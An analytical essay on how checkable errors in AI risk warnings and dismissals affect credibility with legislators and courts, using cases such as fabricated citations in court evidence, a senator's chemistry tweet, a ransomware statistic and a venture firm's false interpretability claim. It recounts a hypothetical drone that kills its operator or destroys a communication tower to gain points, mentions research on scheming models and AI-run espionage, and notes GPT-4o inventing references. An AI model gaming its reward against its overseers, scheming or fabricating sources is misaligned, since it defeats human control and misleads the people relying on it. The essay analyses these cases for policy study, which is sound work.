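# How technical errors in AI risk arguments affect their credibility with policymakers

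## What counts as an error, and what losing credibility means

The credibility of an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on whether its checkable details are right. The question is how much credibility it loses with policymakers (legislators and their staff, ministers, regulators and judges) when those details are wrong. In 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor, gave sworn evidence defending a Minnesota law against election deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened). Two of the academic articles he cited did not exist. In January 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to consider any of his evidence but accepted another professor's evidence about the same danger (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*).

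Hancock's evidence was a warning, meaning a public claim that AI causes or may cause a serious harm. A dismissal is a public claim that such a harm is absent, solved or exaggerated, or that a measure against it is unworkable. Either can contain a technical error, which is a checkable mistake of fact, method, calculation or citation. A judgement that other experts dispute is not a technical error, although people in an argument often call it an error.

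### Five kinds of error

The clearest kind of error is a false statement of fact. For example, Senator Chris Murphy posted in 2023 that ChatGPT "taught itself" advanced chemistry. Melanie Mitchell (2023) describes publicly correcting the claim in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*.

An unsupported citation is a reference to a source that does not support the claim it is cited for. Hancock's two articles are the extreme case because they did not exist. GPT-4o, the AI model he used for drafting, generated them, and he did not check them. The law's challengers also misused a source. They quoted a book by the other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington, as if it ruled out regulating misinformation, but the court pointed out that the same paragraph goes on to describe an argument that could justify regulation. Weak sources are harder to classify. Mitchell refused to sign a 2023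 open letter for a pause in AI training partly because it based a large claim about AI's general abilities on a preprint by Microsoft researchers, whose experiments outsiders could not repeat. That objection is about the strength of the evidence, and a reasonable person could answer it.

Faulty methods and calculations are harder for lay readers to spot, because the facts and references around them may all be correct. The law professor Eric Goldman mentions an example in his comment on the Minnesota case, *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law* (2025). An expert witness in another lawsuit used generative AI to calculate asset values, nobody could reproduce the calculation, and the court doubted the expert's report.

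Often a study is sound, but people claim more than it shows. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and very little to a claim about general reasoning. The model may still reason well, and other evidence may show it, but citing GPQA as evidence for it is a mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings subjective, so whether a claim goes too far is sometimes a matter of judgement. This kind of error can make a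 system look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

Failed forecasts need the most care to classify as errors. Nobody can say a forecast failed until its date has passed, and one with no date can't fail at all. The stated probability matters just as much. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises people to ask, after a false alarm, what probability the warner gave. If ten independent warnings each give a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that none of the ten disasters happens. A forecaster who said 90% does have a miss to explain, though well-calibrated 90% forecasts still miss about one time in ten.

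### Four things that can lose credibility

An error can lower confidence in the claim that contained it, the speaker, the wider concern or the proposed policy. People often fail to distinguish these effects when they say a mistake "discredited" something. The Minnesota case shows that all four can vary separately.

Hancock stood by his substantive points, including the ones with invented references. The court said that the points might be accurate but that this made no difference.

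The mistake hurt the speaker, Hancock, most. The judge wrote that it "shatters his credibility with this Court" and excluded his whole declaration, including its sound references. Goldman expects opponents to quote the judge's words against Hancock in any future case.

Spillover is doubt that spreads from a mistaken claim to other claims, people or concerns connected with it. Here, the doubt did not spread to the wider concern or to West. The court admitted his declaration as general education on deepfakes and their effects on public speech.

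The court refused on the same day to suspend the law, which is why Goldman calls the expert's error "inconsequential" to the outcome so far. This is weaker evidence than it looks that such an error does not affect policy. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated), a page by lawyers for the challengers, the court held that one plaintiff's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that the other plaintiff had waited too long to sue. Neither ground depended on how dangerous deepfakes are, so the state did not need the missing evidence to keep the law in force. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in February 2026.

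A courtroom is also an unusual setting for judging experts. Goldman notes that an expert report there faces an opposing legal team with every reason to look for flaws. The judge must then give written reasons and can distinguish one witness from another. A legislator can quietly stop returning a researcher's calls without giving reasons or making such distinctions, so an outsider may never learn which of the four lost credibility.

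### Three rival expectations

One view is that errors make people doubt the whole concern. The best-known form of this is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. People who could give warnings seem to expect something similar. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found people reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. Both findings concern warnings that did not come true, which are only one of the five kinds of error, and a fear of blame does not show how much blame would follow.

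Others expect errors to matter very little, because financial interests and party decide lawmakers' positions. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, cites up to $200 million that technology companies and investors were raising for two political committees before the 2026 US midterm elections, and a count of 299 federal lobbyists at four companies. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, points to culture instead, arguing that talk of existential risk persuades lawmakers because it fits decades of science fiction. If he is right, correcting errors would change few minds, but he relies on his own experience of policy conversations and offers no measurements. García Martínez, who lobbies British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, expected Conservative and Labour meetings to differ. Among the lawmakers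 who agreed to meet her, she found that professional background, and sometimes seniority, mattered more than party.

The third expectation is that prompt correction preserves trust or even raises it. García Martínez advises advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their field, since in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect". This advice covers candour before a mistake comes to light, which is easier than candour afterwards. The Minnesota judge commended Hancock and the state's Attorney General for conceding the errors promptly, but still excluded the evidence. They conceded only after the other side had found the fake references, so the case is a poor test of how the judge would have treated a volunteered correction.

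These expectations lead to different predictions. If one person's error casts doubt on others, careful people who share that person's concern should lose influence too. If interests determine how people respond, opponents will quote the error, allies will ignore it, and votes will not change. If correction works, speakers who admit an error quickly should do visibly better than those who make the same error and stay silent.

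### How far an error should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a yardstick. Suppose a reader gives a source a 70% chance of being careful. Careful sources make a certain error 10% of the time, careless ones 50% of the time. The reader then finds the error:

P(careful | error) = (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

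The chance that the source is careful falls from 70% to about 32%.

An error should lower a reader's belief in the source's conclusion by less than it lowers their trust in the source. Suppose the reader would believe the conclusion at 90% if the source were careful, and at 40% if it were careless, the same as without the source. Before the error, the reader sees a 70% chance that the source is careful, so belief in the conclusion is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 75%. After the error, that chance drops to 32%, and belief in the conclusion drops to 0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.40, or about 56%. However bad the source turns out to be, belief cannot drop below 40%, because the reader would believe the conclusion that much without the source.

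A reader who also has independent evidence, nine times as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false, starts at 96% belief, and the same error lowers that only to 92%. But if the figures in the "independent" evidence turn out to have been copied from the mistaken source, the reader has counted the same evidence twice, and belief should again fall to 56%. It is therefore rational for an error in one source to lower confidence in others, by an amount that depends on how much they relied on it.

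Whether a drop in belief changes a reader's position on a policy depends on how much confidence the reader requires to support it. If belief falls to 56%, a reader who requires more than 30% to support a cheap precaution will still support it, but one who requires 60% to accept an expensive precaution no longer will.

A reader learns more about a source from an error that careless people make much more often than careful people do. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this.

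| What the reader finds | How often with a careful source | How often with a careless source | Chance the source is careful (was 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelt name in a reference | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| The error in the example | 10% | 50% | 32% |
| An invented reference | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| The error in the example, then a prompt correction | 8% | 10% | 65% |
| A 90% forecast that failed | 10% | 50% | 32% |
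| A 5% forecast that failed | 95% | 100% | 69% |

The correction row assumes that careful sources correct such an error 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. At those rates, a correction restores most of the lost trust, but not all of it. For a correction to leave the source more trusted than before the mistake, careful sources would have to be more than five times as likely as careless ones to make it, which is a hard condition to meet where everyone corrects under pressure. The forecast rows assume that a careless forecaster's "90%" events happen half the time and the "5%" events never happen, so a single "5%" event that fails to happen is almost no evidence that a forecaster is careless.

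Readers do not actually have these numbers in mind. The calculation helps identify when they overreact, as when a legislator drops a well-supported concern over one bad reference, or underreact, as when an ally still trusts a source after a third bad reference.

### How a claim reaches a legislator

A claim may start in a research paper or a speech, and it usually goes through several people before a legislator hears it. A press office or a journalist shortens it, an advocate repeats it, and an aide may put it in a briefing note. An error can enter at any of these points.

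The best measurements of the early steps come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 British university press releases with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on releases from 2014 and 2015 in a replication study with the same main title. Among releases about correlational research, 27% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. News stories exaggerated in the same way 82% of the time when the release did, compared with 16% when it did not. Exaggerated advice showed no such link, and the study cannot prove that the releases caused the stories' wording. Still, it suggests that much of what readers blame on journalists was already in the press release. Exaggerated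 releases were not significantly more likely to get coverage.

The evidence on the advocate's step in AI comes mainly from an advocate's own account. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez describes using a paper on models that scheme against their instructions, by the AI testing group Apollo Research, and an article about it in *The Times*. Lawmakers often asked to keep the press articles she brought. She felt she lacked the authority to make the case for extinction risk herself, so she showed them a statement signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. She also recommends a message simple enough for a parliamentarian to repeat from memory, and warns against too much technical detail. This is sensible advice on persuasion, but following it removes the details in which a mistake would be easiest to see.

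Briefings go to staff alone less often than one might expect. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 went directly to parliamentarians and only 14 to staff alone. Elsewhere, the aide is the first contact. A policy researcher told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides sometimes have no more instruction than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

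Occasionally a legislator introduces a bill that an advocate drafted. Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Any error ControlAI made in the text would appear under Sobel's name.

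## Warnings that contained errors

Legislators can repeat mistakes made by advocates. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, probably did so when he posted his claim about ChatGPT and chemistry. His post is the earliest of six well-known AI warnings that contained a technical error.

### A senator's post about chemistry

On 26 March 2023, Murphy ended a Twitter post about ChatGPT with the warning "Something is coming. We aren't ready." He wrote that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", and that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject but it "decided to teach itself".

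AI researchers responded within hours to Murphy's warning about ChatGPT and chemistry. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that every sentence was incorrect. She was right that nothing in ChatGPT's training resembles a decision to study, since OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, much of it about chemistry. But she went too far in rejecting every sentence. Murphy's remark about programming is true in the sense that OpenAI's engineers wrote no rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and "We aren't ready" is an opinion.

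An unnamed source in The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* traced the claim to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. The transcript of their talk, "The AI Dilemma", makes this believable. In it they describe models that "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". Harris says this was discovered the previous week, and that ChatGPT's release gave over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies.

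The talk included qualifications that were missing from Murphy's tweet. Harris had told the audience he was not saying that the models had minds or goals of their own. Raskin said the chemistry was "just in the model" and that people noticed it only after the release. Murphy wrote that it "wasn't built into the model", which is nearly the reverse. If Murphy's source was the talk, the error came partly from Harris's loose wording and partly from Murphy's own addition.

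According to Gizmodo (2023), Murphy defended the post several hours later, replying that it was easy to "terminology shame" policymakers and that he was "pretty sure" of his premise that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. Twitter attached a note with context from readers. The Daily Beast took one of his replies as a hint that he might have been mistaken, but Mitchell, in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, quotes him accusing his critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. She found this ironic because she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency rules that he did, so the error had first led to a quarrel between people who largely agreed about policy.

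Some doubt also spread to other warnings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told VentureBeat that talk like Murphy's distracted from existing harms, such as tax audits that fell on Black taxpayers at three times the white rate. He thought Murphy was sincere, but he alleged "an organized campaign of fear-mongering" aimed at people in power, while saying he did not know who was behind it. That allegation is much more serious than a badly worded tweet, and his evidence was some op-eds and some deepfake demonstrations in Washington and San Francisco.

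The Daily Beast also made an error when explaining what Murphy had misunderstood. It wrote that ChatGPT ran partly on "GPT-3.4", a model that never existed, instead of GPT-3.5.

None of this visibly held Murphy back. *TIME100 AI 2025*, *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI, called him a rising star in his party and a key voice on an issue that few in Congress speak about (Perrigo, 2025). At a Senate hearing on AI in schools, he suggested that experts should approve AI products before teachers get them, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy. In 2023 he had protested that he was not talking about AI "going rogue and destroying humanity", but in September 2026 he accused AI companies of running a "blind race to build a death machine first" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

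The error was not necessarily harmless. Perrigo ties Murphy's rise to his warnings about job losses, which had nothing to do with chemistry. Axios attributes the alarm in Washington in 2026 to a safety incident at OpenAI and to public warnings from researchers at Anthropic, another leading AI company. A senator also keeps his seat, staff and committee places after a bad tweet, a protection that a researcher who depends on being invited back does not have.

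### The drone that killed its operator

Two months after Murphy's tweet, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He described what sounded like a real test, in which a system looked for surface-to-air missiles and a human operator approved or forbade each strike. "We were training it in simulation," Verdict quotes him as saying. The system earned points for destroying missiles, so the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. "So what did it do?" Hamilton said. "It killed the operator." According to PolitiFact, he said that after further training taught the system not to do this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

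In an invented example, a drone earns 10 points for each missile it destroys, ten missiles appear, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that first kills the operator scores 100. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that strategy scores only 50, so obeying is better. But the penalty doesn't cover destroying the tower, which also silences the operator, so a drone that does this still scores 100.

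No such simulation had taken place. Press reports of the talk appeared on Thursday 1 June, and the correction followed within a day, according to OODA Loop. The society added a notice to its summary of the summit to say that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the notice. An Air Force spokesperson separately denied that the service had run such a simulation.

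Hamilton stood by his conclusion. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. This is a fair point about scoring rules, since the arithmetic above doesn't depend on a test. But people had shared the story because they thought it had happened. A real test would have shown that a working system found this strategy under an actual training method, while a thought experiment shows only that the scoring rule would reward the strategy if a system found it. Someone who had become more worried because of the "test" should have kept only as much of that added worry as the argument alone justified.

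Some later accounts reported both the correction and the concern. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, retell the story, report the denial, and point out that Hamilton's clarification did not rule out such an event. Hamilton had urged caution about relying on AI but had not asked for any particular law, so there is no vote or rule to check for an effect on policy.

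### Eighty per cent of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. More precisely, it linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

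Siegel and colleagues got the figure by labelling eight criminal groups as AI users and counting all of their attacks, without looking for signs of AI in each one. A group that used a chatbot to edit one phishing email would therefore add its whole year's attacks to the total. Their support for the labels was also weak. They cite one source for each group, and only two of the eight titles mention AI. One of these is a prediction that the group Akira would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, yet the total includes all 314 of Akira's attacks in 2024. The other is about Funksec, which accounted for 74 attacks, less than 3% of the total.

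The total is wrong too, and anyone can check this by addition. Further on, the authors list the ten leading "AI-associated" ransomware groups with their attacks in each year. These are the 2024 numbers:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Among the eight "AI users"? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
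| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, the number that Siegel and colleagues give for all recorded ransomware attacks. This match is very unlikely to be chance, and it means the sample left out every other ransomware group and covered only 2024, not two years. The 80.83% is the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. Since the paper's heading calls all ten groups AI-associated, the same method could equally have produced 100%.

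The figure circulated for at least five months with little challenge. TechRadar used it in the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, then read the paper and called it "absolutely ridiculous", as quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. He also mocked the inclusion of Emotet, malware that he said had been gone for years. Siegel and colleagues had credited Emotet with "AI-like features", and had named WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont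 said that incident responders still saw attackers getting in by the usual routes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. The press picked up the criticism about missing evidence of AI use, but nobody seems to have remarked on the sum that reveals the sample.

MIT Sloan took the paper down, posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave a blog post about it a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". These claims were much weaker than the paper's subtitle, which included "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and Siegel came close to admitting that nobody had measured AI use in ransomware.

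The commercial ties made the error look worse. Techzine reports that critics pointed out that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to suspect that the next mistake would also overstate the threat and increase demand for protection, even though it does not make a calculation wrong.

Web searches for the figure in US Congress and UK Parliament documents found nothing. The searches did not cover EU bodies or government agencies, and a briefing can use a number without being published online. In the trade press, Sivesind's article still carried the figure in July 2026.

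Siegel kept his position, and in June 2026 a conference programme, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems*, listed him as a director and as moderator of a panel on securing AI agents. Better evidence later supported the concern. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes extortion groups that use AI to gain leverage over their victims. Beaumont's remark that generative-AI ransomware "is not a thing" was therefore too sweeping, at least for the following year. But he was right about the 80%. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Malwarebytes, which found that intrusions by human hackers at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025.

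### Litres and cubic metres

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical book about OpenAI and the AI industry, contains a unit error in a warning about water use. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, could use 169 litres of water a second, more than a thousand times as much as the municipality's whole population. Her figure for the residents confused litres with cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so she understated the residents' consumption, and therefore overstated the ratio, by a factor of 1,000.

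A reader could have caught this error without seeing the original documents. At 169 litres a second, the data centre would use about 14.6 million litres a day. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, all of them together would use only 14,600 litres a day. Cerrillos has more than 80,000 people, so each would have less than a fifth of a litre a day for drinking, cooking and washing. With the units corrected, each resident uses about 180 litres a day, which is normal for a city, and the planned data centre would have used roughly as much water as the whole municipality. That is still a lot for one site, and a person could reasonably object to it.

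Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that most of the alarm over AI's water use is misplaced, pointed out the mistake in late 2025, about half a year after the book came out. Hao publicly acknowledged it and thanked him. The error could not have influenced the decision about the data centre, which was made before the book was published. A Chilean court partly reversed the centre's permit early in 2024, and Google said later that year that it would start again with an air-cooled design.

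The mistake's effect on the wider concern is harder to judge. It gave Masley an excellent example, but he had many other objections to popular claims about AI and water, and those may have persuaded the people who came to share his view. The wrong ratio is some evidence of how readily reviewers and readers accept a number that fits the story around it, but it has very little bearing on whether data centres strain water supplies in dry places.

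### An expert witness and his references

Of the six warnings, only Jeff Hancock's declaration for the state of Minnesota, which cited two invented articles, led a public official to formally punish the error. He filed it at the beginning of November 2024, and the challengers' lawyers reported the first fake reference about two weeks later. The ransomware and water figures each lasted half a year, although neither was harder to check. The lawyers had a deadline and a client who would gain from finding a mistake.

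Hancock admitted the errors before the end of the month, about seven weeks before the judge excluded his evidence. The consequences of his mistake are on record only because a judge has to give reasons, whereas a legislator can stop using a witness without explaining why.

### A corrected figure in a report on hacking

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The company believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. It said AI had done most of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. Anthropic first wrote that the attack involved thousands of requests per second, but the next day corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

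An attacker making 2,000 requests a second makes 7.2 million in an hour, compared with 18,000 at five a second. The lower rate is still faster than a person can work, so the correction did not affect the main claim that software had carried out most of an attack. But anyone who had used the first figure to judge how much faster AI was than human defenders was off by a factor of several hundred.

Common Dreams reports that Murphy posted "Guys wake the f up" and warned that this would "destroy us" without regulation. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, replied to him. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out openly available models, which compete with Anthropic's own. His charge was about motives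 and the general quality of the evidence. Neither that charge nor Murphy's alarm depended on the number of requests per second, so the corrected figure could hardly change either man's position, as one would expect if interests and prior views matter more than details.

On 17 December, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on cyberattacks and new technology, including AI. Witnesses included Royal Hansen, Google's head of security engineering (Hansen, 2025, *Testimony of Royal Hansen*). *Congress Confronts Rising Threat of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, reports that the subcommittees deliberately avoided proposing specific legislation. The hearing came a month after Anthropic's report, but this timing does not prove that the report led to the hearing, let alone that the correction affected it.

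Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest more in how they orchestrate AI than in their technical skill. Malwarebytes wrote that 2025 had brought the first confirmed cases of attacks run by AI. Those cases may include the campaign Anthropic had reported, in which case treating the Malwarebytes statement as independent support would count the same source twice.

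### Why the cases cannot settle the question

The six cases show that the consequences of an error vary. Murphy and Siegel carried on after theirs, while Hancock lost his whole declaration. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often either result occurs, because they are not a random sample. People know about them because the speaker was prominent, the mistake was funny or the punishment was unusual.

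Published cases can give a badly distorted picture of how much an error damages an expert's credibility. Suppose 100 people who advise legislators on AI each make a serious mistake, and 20 of them quietly stop getting invitations. If journalists write only about people who are still in public life, the penalty will look like zero when it is really 20%. But journalists also like a downfall, and if they mostly cover disgraced experts, the penalty will look far too high. Without knowing which habit is stronger, it is impossible to tell whether the famous cases understate or overstate the penalty. Mistakes that can be explained in a sentence are also more likely to be chosen as cases. The arguments over AI and biological weapons, or over the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, involve many separate claims of very different quality, so they are hard to tell as the story of one blunder.

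It is also unknown what would have happened in each case without the error. Murphy became more prominent on AI after 2023, but AI also became a more prominent issue. He might have risen faster if his claim about chemistry had been correct, or the row might have helped him by making him known as a senator who cared about AI. Other politicians are a poor comparison. Representative Ted Lieu, whom Axios mentions alongside Murphy as a supporter of an AI "kill switch", sits in a different chamber and differs from him in too many other ways.

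The cases of Murphy and Hancock also can't show whether admitting a mistake hurts credibility, because they differ in too many other ways. Murphy defended his mistake and prospered, while Hancock admitted his and lost. But Murphy, an elected official, was answering critics on Twitter about a careless phrase, while Hancock, who held no elected office, was answering a federal judge after swearing to sources that did not exist. Isolating the effect of an admission would require showing similar people the same warning with the same mistake, and randomly choosing who also sees the correction.

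## Dismissals that contained errors

People who play down the risks of AI have also given policymakers false information. In late 2023, one venture capital firm made the same false claim to the White House, the US Senate and the House of Lords.

### A problem that nobody had solved

In November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. Supporters of safety rules often call AI models black boxes because nobody can fully trace how a model arrives at an answer. The letter claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue". The firm made the same claim in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, wrote in a statement to a Senate forum on 6 December that advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem", but did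 not say which advances (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

None fitted the description. Training produces a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's answers are good. Engineers do not write the rules it follows, and the numbers come with no explanation. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies such models, told 80,000 Hours that developers "grow" models instead of designing them. Researchers in his field, interpretability, try to work out from a model's numbers what it is doing and why. A month before the letter to Biden, Anthropic researchers published one of the field's best results. They split the activity of 512 artificial neurons into thousands of simpler features, many of which a person could label, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. But they did this in a toy model with a single layer, far too small to be useful.

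The field has advanced since then. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, describes a demonstration from late 2024. At the time, many models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked inside a small model as it made this mistake and found activity associated with dates, Bible verses and the 9/11 attacks. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but pointed out that finding such a bug in a five-line program would have been trivial.

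Nanda himself has lowered his hopes for interpretability. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he does not expect interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want. Almost two years after the letter, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper on what they still could not do.

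Nanda said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that a16z's sentence was false, and called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later admitted under pressure that it was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter to Biden, called the sentence "clearly incorrect", said he had not proofread it, and added that he did not care much about the issue. Other signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta and the economist Tyler Cowen. A White House aide might reasonably have taken these signatures as a sign that experts had checked the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares know of nobody from the firm or among the signatories who has asked either government to correct the record.

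Casado's comparison of open models with ordinary software also depended on the error. He told senators that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read the code and find its flaws. But someone who downloads an open model gets billions of numbers, and reading them reveals flaws only if the black-box problem has been solved. The error doesn't affect his other arguments, which don't depend on interpretability. He argued that strict rules would favour a few large companies, that academics need models they can afford, and that the United States must stay ahead of China.

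### What the House of Lords did with the claim

The Lords committee did not adopt the claim. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), calls the models "very complex and poorly understood" and describes their workings as a black box in at least four places. In one, the members warn that if a model connected to the water or electricity supply failed, the fault could be extremely hard to fix because the model is a black box. They relied on Sense about Science, a charity, for their basic explanation of the term "black box".

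The committee still used a16z's evidence on other subjects. At least seven footnotes cite it. The report quotes the firm's warning about a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, and cites the firm for the view that talk of existential risk distracts from more immediate harms. The committee's conclusions were close to the firm's on both points, but this is weak evidence of influence because other witnesses had said similar things. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had also warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

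The false claim did not persuade the Lords committee or stop it from using the rest of the firm's evidence. The committee had 41 expert witnesses, more than 900 pages of written evidence and an Oxford computer scientist as its adviser, and it may simply have followed the majority without noticing that one submission contained a glaring error. Casado's admission came too late to help, since the committee published in February 2024. The Minnesota judge, by contrast, knew about Hancock's error when treating Hancock and West separately.

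The committee's sympathy for open models never depended on the false sentence. In November 2024 its chair, Tina Stowell, was still asking the government to avoid policies that limit open-source development, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. Her reasons concerned competition and smaller companies.

Casado also kept his audience. Three months after his statement to the Senate forum, and probably before he admitted the error, he interviewed Senator Todd Young on stage at his firm's conference (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). In December 2024, well after the admission, Casado (2024) published a commentary in *Fortune* urging governments to base AI policy on evidence instead of "existential angst".

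### Four claims about a California bill

By then a16z had won a larger fight, against California's SB 1047. The bill, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophes such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow a safety plan, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

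Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) compared four of the opponents' claims with the text.

| What opponents said | What the bill said | What legislators changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | Developers must give "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" |
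| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Developers submit safety plans under penalty of perjury, which in California means knowingly stating something false | Civil liability for lying replaced perjury |
| The "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI | From 20 June, the duty covered copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but also "a covered model" without that limit | The limit now applied to both |
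| The bill would burden start-ups and academics | The final text covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (train further) | The cost test was itself an addition, to keep small companies out as computing gets cheaper |

The claim about proof is a technical error. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology objected that certainty about every possible use was "virtually impossible". They were right, but the bill expressly did not require certainty.

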